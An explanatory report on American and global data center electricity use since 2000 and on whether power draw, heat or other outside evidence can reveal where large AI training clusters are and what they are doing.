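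Supercomputer operators had faced the same problem for decades, and AI companies adopted a similar design, with powerful chips close together, a very fast network and, increasingly, liquid cooling. The change was abrupt at Meta, whose training jobs usually ran on 128 GPUs until work on language models in 2022 raised the number to 2,000 and then 4,000 within a few weeks.

In other respects, AI sites are closer to cloud data centers. Companies own them, spread them over several buildings, and use them to serve customers as well as to train models. Prometheus shares its campus with Instagram and WhatsApp, according to measuredai. AI companies could also draw on long experience running campuses above 100 MW, which no supercomputing laboratory had needed to build.

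### Data center electricity since 2000

A 2016 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that the electricity use of American data centers rose by nearly 90% from 2000 to 2005, by 24% from 2005 to 2010, and by only 4% from 2010 to 2014. In 2014 they used about 70 terawatt-hours (TWh, or million MWh), an average of about 8,000 MW. The growth rates imply that they used roughly 30 TWh in 2000.

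Growth nearly stopped in the early 2010s even though people were using far more online services. One reason was that operators learned to run several jobs on one server. By the formula above, an ordinary server draws 37% of its full power when it is busy 10% of the time and 44% when it is busy 20% of the time. Doubling its work therefore adds only 19% to its electricity use, and the operator can switch off the second server that would otherwise have done the extra work.

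Companies also moved work from their own server rooms to large cloud sites, which need much less electricity for cooling, and servers did more computation per watt. The IEA likewise says that efficiency gains in the early 2010s offset most of the effect of growing use.

Electricity use began to climb again in the second half of the decade. Smith and colleagues cite several outside estimates of 60–80 TWh for around 2017, and they put 2024 use at 192 TWh, or 4.7% of American electricity. Berkeley Lab (2025) says use tripled over a decade.

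Estimates for recent years are still changing. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) put US data centers' electricity use in 2023 at 176 TWh, according to Mercom India's *US Data Center Electricity Demand Could Triple by 2028*. The newer study by Smith and colleagues estimates 14% growth from 2023 to 2024, which implies about 168 TWh for 2023. They lowered the earlier figures mainly because newer data showed fewer GPU shipments and they now assume that servers answering AI requests are idle more often.

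AI servers explain much, but not all, of the renewed growth in electricity use. The number of servers in American data centers rose from 16.3 million in 2018 to 30.9 million in 2024. Only 4.2 million of the servers in 2024 had GPUs or other AI chips, though each of these draws far more power than an ordinary server. Smith and colleagues attribute the growth to both kinds of server. They project that electricity use will rise 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, to about 300 TWh, and expect AI servers to use 55% of all data center electricity by 2030.

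Data centers worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to the IEA. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts growth in the world's total electricity demand at 3%. Use at AI-focused data centers grew by about 50%. If use at other data centers didn't fall, the 17% and 50% growth rates mean that AI-focused sites used no more than about a third of all data center electricity in 2024. The IEA expects data centers to use 950 TWh in 2030, with use at AI-focused sites tripling.

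### Why the total says little about one machine

The same annual electricity use can come from many small sites or fewer large ones. For example, 485 TWh a year is an average of 55 GW, which is the combined draw of about 2,200 data centers at 25 MW each or 55 campuses at 1 GW each.

Total data center electricity use and the power draw of the fastest supercomputers have often followed different trends. Between 2000 and 2005, American data centers nearly doubled their electricity use, but the fastest supercomputer still drew only 2 to 3 MW. From 2010 to 2014, the data centers' use was almost flat, while the power draw of the top machine on the TOP500 list rose from 4 MW (Tianhe-1A) to 17.8 MW (Tianhe-2).

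Even the largest machine today accounts for a small share of the electricity used by the world's data centers. At 60–80% of capacity and a PUE of 1.2, Colossus 2 would use 8 to 10 TWh a year, or about 2% of what data centers used worldwide in 2025. LineShine would use less than 0.1% if it ran at full power all year. A new record-setting machine of either kind could therefore add less to the total than the error in the sector estimate, so a flat or rising total doesn't show whether individual machines are getting larger.

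### Whether power can identify AI training

Small and medium AI clusters can't be distinguished from ordinary data centers by their power use. GPT-4's training cluster drew about 22 MW, which is within the IEA's range for a conventional site. Meta sized each of its two clusters of about 24,000 H100s to use all the power available in one of its ordinary data center buildings.

A site's past electricity use can be a misleading guide to where the next large AI cluster will be. New Albany ranked 13th in electricity use among Meta's 18 listed data center sites in 2024, just before the company began turning it into its largest AI site. Someone using that year's data to look for the next large cluster would probably have started with Prineville, Oregon, which used more than three times as much electricity as New Albany.

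Very large new sites are easier to recognise as AI sites. Meta's biggest campus averaged less than 200 MW in 2024, so a company that builds a single campus for 500 MW or more probably intends it for AI. Such a site is also hard to hide. At Prometheus, Epoch AI added infrared drone video from August 2026 to its satellite images. The video showed warm roof vents on four of six tents and turbines running at the gas plant next to them. It shows which buildings were using power, but not what the computers inside were doing.

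Some other industrial sites need as much power as a large AI site. An aluminium smelter uses roughly 14 MWh per tonne of metal, so one that makes 500,000 tonnes a year draws about 800 MW continuously. The largest bitcoin mines draw hundreds of megawatts and, like AI sites, consist of densely packed chips and cooling equipment. Nowicka compares the effect of 100–300 MW AI clusters on the grid to that of energy-intensive factories.

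Meta is using a substation near New Albany that was built for an Intel chip factory, drawing up to 250 MW until the end of 2028. Intel had contracted for up to 500 MW there, measuredai reports, but delayed the project. Power data alone would not distinguish the two customers, but inspecting the buildings would.

Total power is also a poor way to tell which of a company's sites are mainly for AI. Google's four campuses in central Ohio together have about 1 GW of computing capacity, according to measuredai, and only around half of it is for AI. The rest runs services such as Search, Gmail and YouTube.

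Training is even harder to distinguish from the use of finished models, because both can run on the same chips in the same building. Data Center Frontier's *Meta's Dual-Track Data Center Strategy* describes Prometheus as built for both. Smith and colleagues assume that training took about 35% of the power used by American AI servers in 2024 and will take only 20% by 2030. On those figures, most of the power at a typical AI site already goes to other uses.

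If training servers really draw twice as much power as servers answering requests, average load might help an observer tell them apart. The observer would need to know the number and type of chips as well as the metered power, and if a company mixed the two jobs, the reading would fall in between. The result would also depend on the disputed figure for idle power.

Readings taken many times a second would be more informative, because the power draw of a large training run swings in a regular rhythm. But the IEA reports that using trained models also causes large, rapid swings, and scientific simulations can too. Batteries and filler work would hide much of the pattern from a meter outside the site.

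*Are you secretly training AI?* (Cankaya, 2024) proposes detecting secret training by combining several kinds of evidence, including heat, power use and network traffic. A company might disguise any one of these, but disguising all of them at a large site would be difficult. This argument is theoretical and isn't supported by measurements. It also applies only to large-scale training, so a run the size of DeepSeek V3's, at around 3 MW, would probably escape notice.
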